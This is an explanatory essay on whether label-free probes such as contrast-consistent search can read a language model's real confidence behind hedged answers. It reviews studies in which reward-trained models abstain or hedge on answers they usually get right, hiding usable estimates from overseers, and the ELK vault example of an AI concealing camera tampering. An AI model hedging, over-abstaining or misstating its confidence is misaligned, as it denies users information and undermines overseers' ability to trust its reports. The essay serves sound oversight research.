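# Whether unsupervised probes can reveal a language model's true confidence without labels

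## The problem of checking a hedged answer from inside the model

Language models often express certainty in their answers, using words like "definitely" and "probably" or figures like "about 70%". This stated confidence may not match whatever confidence the model has internally. To avoid relying on the wording, researchers have built probes, which are small classifiers that use the numbers a model computes while processing a sentence to classify it, for instance as true or false. Unsupervised, or label-free, probes are built without information about which sentences are true. If such a probe could recover a model's real confidence, an overseer (a person or system that checks the model's work) could use it on questions that no human can answer.

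Suppose an engineer asks a model whether a new alloy will survive fifty years in seawater, and the model answers, "It could go either way." Nobody can check the answer for decades. The model may be unsure, or it may have learned in training to give noncommittal answers because they are rarely penalized, even when its internal state leans towards yes. In the second case, the model has a usable estimate that the engineer never sees.

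Ordinary training incentives can produce such a habit. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes a scheme that gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% at λ = 1, which the paper suggests for homework help, and 99% at λ = 100, which it suggests for medical diagnosis. At λ = 100, a model that maximised its expected score would say "I don't know" both to a question it had almost no chance of getting right and to one it would get right 98 times in 100.

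Real models need not follow even that rule. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) cautions that the uncertainty behind a trained answer-or-abstain policy may not match the true probability of being correct. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), for example, applied the same three-way reward to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on problems with numerical answers. At a penalty of about 2.9, the model abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight earlier attempts and on 1% of the rest, so abstaining was still related to difficulty. At a penalty of about 9.4, it abstained even on problems it always solved. This is one small model, and "I don't know" is blunter than "it could go either way", but the experiment shows that a noncommittal answer can come from the reward and not from ignorance.

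People also hedge for reasons other than doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes how speakers soften their statements out of politeness, more so towards someone of higher status, and to protect their credibility in case they are wrong. A model trained on human text could have learned to use hedged wording without having the reasons people have for using it.

Researchers report too little hedging more often than too much. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models favoured decisiveness and used few hedges, including one study where their stated confidence averaged 94%. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing, and coded the hedges that the models produced unprompted. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared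 with 40.2% for unhedged answers. A hedge is therefore some evidence that an answer is wrong, but more than a third of the hedged answers were right, and 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge.

### Why a hedge passes coherence checks

When nobody can check a model's answers against the world, an overseer can still check them against each other. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked models for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, the probability that it would not. The two should sum to 1, so they measured the violation as |Pr(A) − (1 − Pr(not A))|. It exceeded 0.2 on 52.6% of the question pairs for GPT-3.5-turbo and on 10.9% for GPT-4. Each violation shows that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but not which one.

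A hedge gives this check nothing to find. Take a model whose credence in a claim, meaning its own degree of belief from 0 to 1, is 0.9:

| Stated for the claim | Stated for its negation | Sum | Violation | Gap between credence and stated figure for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 |

A model that assigns 50% to both a statement and its negation hides its credence completely, but its answers always sum to 100%. It therefore scores better on a consistency check than a model that reports its actual credence in the statement but gives a slightly wrong probability for the negation.

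Adding more checks helps less than one might hope. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used ten in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They point out that a forecaster who gives 50% to everything passes the checks on negation, paraphrase and expected evidence (the rule that a forecast must equal the average of what it would become after learning some further fact). A constant 50% passes seven of the ten. One of the three it fails is the rule that the probability of P times the probability of Q given P must equal the probability of both, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. But a model that treats unrelated claims as independent coin tosses, giving 0.25 to "both" and 0.75 to "either", passes all ten, as does any other probability distribution, including one that has nothing to do with the model's beliefs.

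Paleka and colleagues expect that a forecaster would struggle to stay consistent across many checks without a consistent model of the world. This may well be right for forecasters that are trying to be accurate. Violations of the conditional rule just described correlated strongly with their forecasters' error (0.92 on questions from forecasting sites, 0.71 on questions generated from news articles). For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the more negation-consistent forecasters were, if anything, slightly less accurate. The coin-tossing model, however, needs to recognise only how claims relate logically and can do so without any knowledge of alloys.

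### Activations and probes

If the wording is a weak guide and cross-checking it cannot expose a hedge, the remaining place to look is inside the model. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, for each token, and the next layer takes these lists as input. Each list is called an activation. Activations hold what the model has computed so far about the text, including information that may never appear in the output.

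A linear probe reads a property off an activation with a weighted sum. In the form that Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, use, the probability that a statement is true is

p = σ(θ · φ + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here φ is the activation, θ is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a toy activation of three numbers, φ = (2, −1, 0.5), with weights θ = (1, 0.5, −1) and b = 0.4, the weighted sum is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. Adding b gives 1.4, and σ(1.4) is about 0.80. Geometrically, θ is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction an activation lies, without changing the model.

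What a probe measures depends on how its builder chooses θ and b. For a supervised probe, the builder collects statements with correctness labels, which record whether each statement is true, and adjusts θ and b until the output is near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. Such labels are easy to collect for statements like "Cats are mammals" and "22 + 59 = 237". The builder of a label-free probe has the same activations but no labels, and must instead look for a direction that behaves as truth should, such as by giving opposite values to "Yes" and "No" as answers to the same question.

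### Calibration and AUROC

Researchers use two measures to judge a probe, and the difference between them matters for hedged answers. The first, calibration, is the match between confidence and accuracy. A probe that gives 0.7 to a hundred claims is calibrated at that level if about seventy of them are true. If it gives 0.9 to a hundred claims and sixty are true, it is overconfident.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a random true claim gets a higher score than a random false one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two true claims score 0.9 and 0.6, and two false claims score 0.7 and 0.2. The true claim scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs (all except 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. When Sadi and colleagues used the wording of an answer to predict whether it was wrong, the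 AUROC was 0.56.

A good result on one measure does not imply a good result on the other. Dividing all four scores above by ten leaves the AUROC at 0.75, because the order stays the same, but a true claim now scores 0.09. If half the claims in a set are true, scoring every claim 0.5 gives perfect calibration but an AUROC of only 0.5. The blanket hedge therefore passes both a calibration test and a negation test without giving the overseer any information about a particular claim.

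To judge hedges, a probe must rank answers well and also give sensible confidence on questions where a hedge would be right, and good ranking on ordinary questions does not guarantee this. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value statements that have no objective answer. Some of their methods ranked the mathematics solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but every method they tried without labels for the task was about as confident on the political statements as on the mathematics.

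### Letting a probe overrule the model's words

The proposal is that an overseer should rely on the probe when a model hedges. Suppose the model says the alloy might survive or might fail. If the probe outputs 0.95 for "the alloy will survive", the overseer treats the hedge as a habit and concludes that the model is confident the alloy will survive. If the probe outputs 0.52, the overseer accepts that the model is uncertain.

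Checking a hedged answer from inside a model makes sense only if the model's activations can carry an answer that its words do not. There is good evidence that they can, at least in models built for the purpose. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, from the research group EleutherAI, fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially on the middle layers, usually recovered the correct answer regardless of what the model wrote. But the most successful probes learned from labels. The models also gave wrong answers rather than vague ones, and finding a definite answer behind a wrong one is easier than deciding whether there is a definite answer at all.

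Wrongly high outputs also do more harm than wrongly low ones. A mistaken 0.52 leaves the engineer as unsure as she was before, whereas a mistaken 0.95 leads her to ignore an accurate hedge and rely on confidence the model never had.

### Why the probe should do without labels

A supervised probe would be the obvious choice if labels were available, but there are none for the alloy or for any other question beyond what people can currently judge. An overseer most needs help with these questions, since on easier ones she could ignore the hedge and look up the answer.

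Using experts' best judgement as the label creates a different problem, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary security system called the SmartVault. An AI runs a vault that holds a diamond, and part of the AI predicts what the security camera will show after a given series of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while a doctored camera still shows it in place. The AI must represent the tampering internally to predict that image correctly. The developers therefore train a "reporter", an added component that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases simple enough for people to label.

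Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on those cases. A direct translator converts what the AI has worked out into human terms. A human simulator reports what a person watching the video would conclude. As long as the labels are right, the two give identical answers, so training doesn't favour either. But if people mislabel 30 cases out of 1,000, the direct translator agrees with 970 labels and the human simulator with all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. A probe for the alloy question could go wrong in the same way. If it learned from experts' opinions, and experts on alloys are evenly split, its output of 0.5 might reflect that split even where the model's own state strongly favours one answer.

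The Alignment Research Center (ARC) named this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in its 2021 report and described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. ARC proposed a series of training strategies, found a counterexample to each, and left the problem open. A year later, Burns and colleagues published contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction in activation space along which a statement and its negation get opposite, confident values. CCS uses neither correctness labels nor the model's own answers, so it isn't trained to reproduce human judgments. It may still not find the model's view of the truth, because a model may also represent what people believe, and those beliefs can be just as consistent under negation.

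Probes trained without labels are less accurate than supervised ones even when everything works. Across ten datasets and five models, Burns and colleagues' supervised probe averaged 83.7% accuracy and CCS averaged 71.2%. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one option, averaged 67.2%. Burns and colleagues could measure these differences because their test questions had known answers. The alloy question has no known answer to check against, and Canavan and colleagues warn that a label-free method may fail there without anyone noticing.

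## What a model's true confidence could be

An overseer who trusts a probe's 0.95 over the model's hedged answer assumes that the number corresponds to some fact about the model. Researchers use "confidence" for at least four different quantities. When the model knows a fact well, all four are likely to be high, so it matters little which one the probe has found. When the model is firmly wrong, some can be high while others are low.

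### Four candidates and one misconception

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) begins with a model that gives Sydney, rather than Canberra, as the capital of Australia. Suppose a model gives this answer without hedging every time someone asks.

One candidate for a model's true confidence is the probability it gives the answer tokens. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so anyone with access to those numbers can look up the one for "Sydney". If the model holds a firm misconception, that probability will be high. But the probability that a word comes next depends on more than whether the claim is true. A model could split its probability between "Sydney" and "It's Sydney" without any doubt about the fact. The raw probabilities can also be far too extreme. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw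 and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o factual questions with four options, and had to divide the scores behind its probabilities by 4.1 to make the probabilities match its accuracy. With two options, that would turn a raw 0.99 into about 0.75. They calculated the 4.1 from a thousand questions with known answers, so the correction relied on correctness labels.

Stated confidence is simpler to obtain, since one only has to ask the model how confident it is, and it might output "95%". A similar measure, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true.

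A supervised probe can give a very different number. If the activations for "Sydney" resemble those for wrong answers in the probe's training set, the probe might output 0.2 even though the model keeps answering "Sydney".

The last candidate is the internal state that determines whether the model commits to an answer or abstains. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) studied how persistent models' errors are by using steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. In three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, steering towards "unknown" raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on errors that the model rarely repeated when asked again. Abstention rose by only 2 to 5 points on errors that the model repeated in at least four of five further attempts, as a model that always answers "Sydney" would.

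| Candidate | How to obtain it | Illustrative value for "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer tokens | Read it from the model's output probabilities | 0.95 |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model | "95%" |
| Estimate of a supervised probe | Train a classifier on activations and correctness labels | 0.20 |
| State that drives commitment | Find activations that predict whether the model answers or abstains | Strongly towards answering |

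These values are invented, but Cho and colleagues found a similar split in real models. They used TruthfulQA, 817 questions built around common misconceptions, with right and wrong answers supplied. In four models, supervised probes separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.94. Three measures based on the models' output, including P(True), scored 0.44 to 0.64, and CCS scored 0.54 to 0.85. The supervised probes had no such advantage on ordinary questions. On three other question sets, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 in Qwen2-7B, about the same as a simple classifier on the activations.

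Cho and colleagues also report that probes trained on stand-ins for uncertainty, such as the entropy (spread) of the model's output probabilities, failed to separate right answers from wrong ones. This is a failure only if the probes are meant to catch errors. If a model is confident that Sydney is Australia's capital, a probe that measured its uncertainty perfectly would find little and so miss the mistake.

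### Why a correctness probe does not measure belief

It is tempting to treat the most accurate signal as the model's real opinion, but the way a supervised probe learns gives no reason to. Take all the training answers that produce the same activation, and suppose a share q of them are correct. If the probe outputs p for that activation, the usual training penalty averages

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

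Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = q. A flexible enough probe with enough data therefore learns how often answers with a given activation are correct, and a linear probe approximates this. That frequency depends on the model, the world and which questions the probe's builder collected, whereas a credence depends only on the model.

A probe's output can differ from the model's credence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95 in both well-known facts and well-known misconceptions, and its activations for the two are identical. A probe trained on 90 facts labeled true and 10 misconceptions labeled false outputs 0.9 for "Sydney is the capital of Australia". If the training set instead has 10 facts and 90 misconceptions, the probe outputs 0.1, although the model's credence is still 0.95.

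Real activations must differ between facts and misconceptions, since otherwise the probes on TruthfulQA could not have worked. One explanation is that the model represents Sydney as wrong but repeats it because people often write it. The probe's 0.2 would then be close to the model's credence. Another is that the activations encode something correlated with error, such as an answer being a popular cliché, while the model believes the cliché. Similarly, an observer could learn that a friend is usually wrong when reciting famous "facts", even though the friend believes them.

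Cho and colleagues report evidence on both sides. Steering Qwen2-7B along the probe's direction lowered its error rate from 61% to 52%, while steering along a random direction changed it by less than one point. So the direction does affect answers, though most of the errors remained. But probes trained on TruthfulQA alone did little better than guessing on three other question sets, with AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66. On a fourth, HaluEval, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, which means they tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. A probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. Training on several sets together brought most of the larger models up to between 0.73 and 0.91. If the direction represented the model's general opinion of what is true, the probe should have worked across question sets without this extra training.

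### Signals that move separately

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared the internal directions for accuracy and stated confidence. They had models answer each question 50 times and trained a linear probe to predict the share of correct answers. They trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked only how sure it was. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained 55% of the variation on new questions, and the confidence probe explained 85%. The cosine similarity between the probes' weights, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar found the same separation in two other models and concluded that a model has an internal estimate of its own accuracy, but its stated confidence doesn't reflect that estimate.

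The near-zero cosine is weaker evidence than it seems, because two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and a probe's weights depend on noise in the activations as well as on the property it detects. Sadeghi and Becker found that the direction that best detected a concept differed from the one that best steered it in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Miao and Ungar's two probes also read activations from different prompts. When Miao and Ungar instead compared average activations for high and low values of each quantity, the cosine reached +0.26 if the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 if it solved the problem and rated itself in the same response. The relation between the two signals seems to depend heavily on how the model is prompted.

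A more direct test is to change the conversation and see whether the signals move together. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions and followed each answer with another user message. He measured four signals before and after this message, including a correctness probe trained on the first answers and then left unchanged.

| Signal | Change after the user asks again | Change after the user disagrees and offers a wrong answer | AUROC before and after the wrong answer |
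|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −0.10 | −0.17 | 0.56, then 0.73 |
| Probability of the answer tokens | +0.14 | +0.02 | 0.85, then 0.63 |
| Correctness probe | +0.15 | −0.03 | 0.85, then 0.65 |
| P(True) | +0.01 | −0.26 | 0.85, then 0.86 |

When asked again, the model corrected none of its wrong answers and changed only five right answers to wrong ones, yet one signal fell, two rose and one stayed the same. The probe's score rose even on answers that remained wrong, by 0.32 on questions not used in its training. Tran therefore interprets the score as tracking the answer the model keeps, whether or not that answer is true. The result held on unseen questions in Llama-3-8B but not in four other models, and he did not test whether the probe's direction influences the answers.

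Tran argues that signals which respond to different messages, and disagree on the same conversation, cannot all estimate one underlying confidence. This is right, but such a confidence could still exist. If four thermometers in a room disagree, at least three are wrong, but the room still has a temperature. P(True) ranked the answers about equally well before and after the wrong suggestion, as a good measure of confidence would. But Tran needed correctness labels to find out which signal had remained reliable, which is a problem for an overseer without labels.

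### The state behind committing to an answer

People usually act on what they believe, so a state that controls whether a model answers is a better candidate for its credence than one that merely predicts whether it is right. The *Nature Machine Intelligence* paper by Kumaran and colleagues gives causal evidence for such a state. They first had four models answer 1,000 questions with no option to abstain, and recorded token probabilities and stated confidence. They then repeated the questions with "abstain" as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its token probabilities from the first round predicted which ones far better than question difficulty did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its calibrated probability was about 77%. Stated confidence correlated only weakly with token probability, at 0.3 to 0.4, but the two together predicted abstention better than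 either alone.

For the causal test, Kumaran and colleagues took the difference in Gemma 3 27B's activations between questions where it strongly preferred an answer over abstaining and questions where it barely did. They then added this difference to the activations on new questions, or subtracted it. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. By those figures, about half of the additional answers were correct, compared with 25% for guessing among four options, so the model often had a usable answer when it abstained.

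The experiment shows that activations control abstention, but not that they represent only a degree of belief. The researchers defined the direction by comparing the model's preference for answering with its preference for abstaining, so it could represent caution as well as confidence. In a final phase, they told models to abstain below a given confidence. GPT-4o was so cautious that, with a threshold of about 46%, it abstained half the time even when its calibrated confidence was 80%.

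In a follow-up paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked eight models for an answer and a stated confidence, and only later whether to show that answer to a user or withhold it. Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Token probabilities showed no such gap. Part of the gap could arise because a model withholds any answer whose stated confidence is below some level. Stated confidence would then predict withholding very well, even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. In the four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

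The same split appeared inside Gemma 4 31B. Just after the model had answered, before withholding was mentioned, a probe predicted its later decision about whether to withhold with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached 0.66, and the directions of the two signals were roughly perpendicular. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence (2026)* also locates the source of stated confidence just after the answer. Steering there changed the confidence a model later stated, while steering at nearby control positions did not. A model's stated confidence can therefore draw on a real internal state and still be a poor predictor of whether its answer is correct.

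A state that predicts commitment at 0.94 and correctness at 0.66 could still be a credence, since people also act on false beliefs. Caution is a more serious problem for treating readiness to commit as credence. The model in the previous section that lost 100 points for a wrong answer would withhold an answer it was 98% sure of, so its readiness to commit would be low even though its credence was high. The overseer wants to detect the confidence behind this kind of hedge, but a probe that had found readiness to commit would give a low reading on the alloy, and she would mistake the model's trained caution for doubt.

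### When an internal state counts as a belief

Some researchers doubt that language models have beliefs, arguing that they only predict the next word. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply that this confuses what a system was trained for with how it succeeds. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but they still track the truth because doing so is useful. Whether a language model also tracks the truth is an empirical question. The paper proposes four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

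Accuracy requires the state to be mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs, because true beliefs ought to help explain why the model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that requiring reasonable beliefs would be more philosophically satisfying, since a model trained on falsehoods could have good reason to believe them. They choose accuracy because it is easier to test. They also concede that many properties, such as being true and easy to verify online, coincide with truth on any set of settled facts. In earlier work, they retested a supervised probe that scored over 80% on common facts, and its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once they added negated sentences.

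A model may also hold misconceptions. If it believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a probe that marks this claim false gains accuracy by misreporting the belief. Accuracy can therefore help to identify beliefs only on questions where there is already reason to think the model believes the truth.

Coherence requires the state to obey the rules of probability, to stay the same when someone rewords a sentence, and to extend to combinations such as "A and B". Without coherence, there would be no single answer to what the model thinks. Like the consistency checks in the previous section, a test of coherence needs no known answers. But Herrmann and Levinstein consider it too weak on its own, because the beliefs of most Westerners are roughly as coherent as the truth.

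Uniformity requires the same way of reading the model's state to work across subjects, from city locations to arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement, and it is the easiest to dispute, because a model could have beliefs about both cities and numbers but store them in different ways. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this, but answer that beliefs stored this way would be of little use to someone trying to read them on a new topic. They saw weak evidence against uniformity in 2024, and the poor transfer that Cho and colleagues found adds to it.

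The final condition, use, is that the model relies on the state as one relies on a belief. If shifting a model's activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes it recommend a newspaper for a walk in the rain, the model was using that belief. In the Australian example, one could ask the model which city to fly to for a tour of the national parliament. If it answers Canberra, it has some grasp of the truth despite its false statement. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that use is hard to test in general, because nobody knows the overall procedure a model uses to turn beliefs into text. True beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two would write different things. Sadeghi and Becker's result adds another difficulty, since a probe's direction may steer the model poorly even when the model uses the property that the probe detects.

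None of the four candidates clearly meets all these conditions. The state behind commitment does well on use, at least for abstaining, but poorly on accuracy. Supervised probes are highly accurate on their own question sets but have a modest effect on behaviour.

### What a probe must do to judge a hedge

An overseer who lets a probe overrule a hedge relies on five premises.

1. There is one credence to find. The model must have a single degree of belief in "the alloy will survive". If its words, its token probabilities and its decisions to commit each draw on a different state, then asking whether it is really unsure has no single answer.

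2. The probe finds that credence rather than something else. It could instead have found how often similar answers are right, how willing the model is to commit, what most people think, or what a character the model is imitating would believe.

3. The probe's scale is meaningful. An output of 0.95 has to correspond to a strong belief and 0.52 to real doubt. A high AUROC does not establish this.

4. The reading holds on the disputed question. A probe can do well on every question with a known answer and still fail on a fifty-year forecast about an alloy, just as probes that worked on TruthfulQA ranked answers the wrong way round on HaluEval.

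5. The overseer can know all this without labels. Coherence tests and some steering experiments need no correctness labels. But Kumaran and colleagues used labels to set the scale of token probabilities, Tran used them to see which signal had held up, and Cho and colleagues used them to discover that their probes had failed to transfer.

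## How contrast-consistent search trains a probe without labels

Instead of correctness labels, contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses the logical fact that exactly one of "Yes" and "No" is right for a question with a yes-or-no answer. Burns and colleagues start with a list of such questions and a language model that they leave unchanged, and use this fact to set the weights θ and the constant b of a linear probe.

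### From a question to two numbers

The researcher first writes each question twice, with opposite answers. For the alloy, one version is "Will this alloy survive fifty years in seawater? Yes" and the other ends in "No". The two versions form a contrast pair, and one of them is true, but nobody needs to know which. Other pairs of answers also work. Burns and colleagues used "positive" and "negative" for film reviews, and "choice 1" and "choice 2" for choosing between two story endings.

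The model then processes both versions, and the researcher records the activation at the last token of each. The last token is the safest choice in a model that processes text from left to right, because its activation can reflect both the question and the proposed answer. Burns and colleagues used activations from the last layer except when comparing layers.

Each pair of activations comes from two statements, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and only one of them is true. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the difference in wording as the most salient feature of the pairs, meaning the one that accounts for most of the variation between them. A probe could meet the consistency requirement perfectly by giving 1 to every statement ending in "Yes" and 0 to every statement ending in "No", but this would be no use to an overseer.

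To remove the wording, Burns and colleagues average the activations of all the "Yes" statements and subtract this mean from each of them, then do the same for the "No" statements. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first depends on the word (3 for "Yes", −3 for "No") and the second on truth (1 for true, −1 for false). If "Yes" is the right answer to half the questions, the subtraction works like this:

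| Statement | Activation | Mean of its group | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in "Yes", true | (3, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Ends in "Yes", false | (3, −1) | (3, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Ends in "No", true | (−3, 1) | (−3, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Ends in "No", false | (−3, −1) | (−3, 0) | (0, −1) |

The first number is now zero everywhere, so the probe can only use the second.

This step needs a whole set of questions. If the engineer had only the alloy question, the mean of the "Yes" group would be the alloy activation itself, and subtracting it would leave only zeros. She would have to add many other questions, and the result would depend partly on which ones she chose. She would need them even if the probe had already been trained on other data. When Burns and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, they calculated new means for the second dataset.

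Finally, the usual linear-probe formula turns each adjusted activation into a probability, written p⁺ for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ for the "No" statement.

### The loss that replaces the labels

With random weights, p⁺ and p⁻ mean nothing. Training changes θ and b to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the two outputs behave unlike the probabilities of a statement and its negation. The loss has two terms. The consistency loss penalises pairs that do not sum to 1:

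L_consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

The confidence loss penalises pairs in which neither output is close to 0:

L_confidence = (min{p⁺, p⁻})²

For a pair with p⁺ = 0.8 and p⁻ = 0.3, the consistency loss is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.3² = 0.09, so the total is 0.10. Other pairs show why Burns and colleagues needed both terms:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
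|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

A probe trained with only the consistency loss could reach a perfect score by giving 0.5 to everything, the same blanket hedge that passes a coherence check on a model's words. A probe trained with only the confidence loss could do so by giving 0 to everything. Burns and colleagues also interpret the confidence loss as the law of excluded middle, the rule of logic that every statement is either true or false. However, this loss pushes the probe away from 0.5 even on questions where 0.5 would be correct.

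The total loss is the average over all pairs. For the pair above, the loss is four times as sensitive to p⁻ as to p⁺, so a training step mainly lowers p⁻ from 0.3. A probe whose output didn't depend on the activations would do best by giving 0.4 to every statement, for a loss of 0.20. An average well below 0.20 therefore shows that the probe uses some feature of the activations that separates the two halves of the pairs, though it doesn't show that this feature is truth.

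Training can settle on a poor solution, so Burns and colleagues ran it ten times from random starting weights and kept the run with the lowest loss. Choosing a run this way needs no labels, but it doesn't guarantee a unique answer. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a re-analysis of the 2022 results, reports that many probes with mutually perpendicular directions reach a low loss and high accuracy.

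To answer a question, the researcher averages the two estimates that the answer is "Yes":

p = ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

For outputs of 0.8 and 0.3, this gives ½(0.8 + 0.7) = 0.75, and the probe answers "Yes" because 0.75 is above 0.5. The average doesn't show whether the two outputs are consistent with each other. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a final reading of 0.5, but so do outputs of 0.9 and 0.9, where the probe rates both "Yes" and "No" as very likely.

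### What the 2022 experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets covering film and product reviews, news topics, story endings, reading comprehension and everyday physical reasoning. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained on 60% and tested on the rest. They phrased each task in about nine ways.

Burns and colleagues compared contrast-consistent search with the models' own answers and with a supervised probe. They got the models' answers by zero-shot prompting, which means asking the question without any solved examples and taking whichever answer the model gives the higher probability. Models often favour one answer regardless of the question, so the researchers shifted the threshold until each answer came up half the time. They call this calibrated zero-shot prompting, although it corrects only the balance of answers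 and does not match confidence to accuracy. The supervised probe gave an estimate of the best a linear probe could do.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
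| Mean without T0 | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

Burns and colleagues left T0 out of the mean because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Much of CCS's four-point advantage comes from T5. Without T5, the mean is 71.1% for CCS and 69.3% for the models' own answers. CCS's accuracy also varied about half as much as that of zero-shot prompting when the phrasing of a task changed.

These models date from 2019 to 2021, and only GPT-J is autoregressive, meaning it generates one token after another as today's chatbots do. CCS reached 61.7% on GPT-J, not far above guessing. The re-analysis also reports that CCS sometimes fails on GPT models, and it recommends UnifiedQA for clean results.

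CCS can still find information that a model's output lacks. Burns and colleagues tested it on a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. They put "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the text, so the output at the last token should reveal little about the sentiment. On Amazon product reviews, CCS was 93.7% accurate, compared with 71.6% for a method based on the output. Probes also transferred between tasks. Those trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. The Amazon probes must therefore have learned more than a quirk of those reviews.

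It is less clear how much of this success is due to the loss. *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* argues that the pairs account for almost all of CCS's performance, since standard unsupervised methods perform about as well when given the pairs. In the 2022 paper, taking the direction of greatest variation between the two halves of the pairs gave 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS. The re-analysis found that even linear probes with random weights could be very accurate, although CCS did better than chance variation among random probes would explain. It therefore recommends comparing CCS with random probes rather than with guessing.

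### The misleading prefix

In the experiment closest to the problem of a hedging model, Burns and colleagues tried to make models' answers worse without changing what the models had learned. Before each question, they placed a series of absurd answers, such as that Abraham Lincoln was the US president in 1955 and that the 1992 Olympics were held on the moon. They expected a model to continue the pattern and answer wrongly even if it had learned the correct answer.

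In UnifiedQA, the prefix lowered zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But the prefix affected no other model this strongly. In DeBERTa, it lowered CCS accuracy (78.5% to 75.4%) more than zero-shot accuracy (76.3% to 75.5%).

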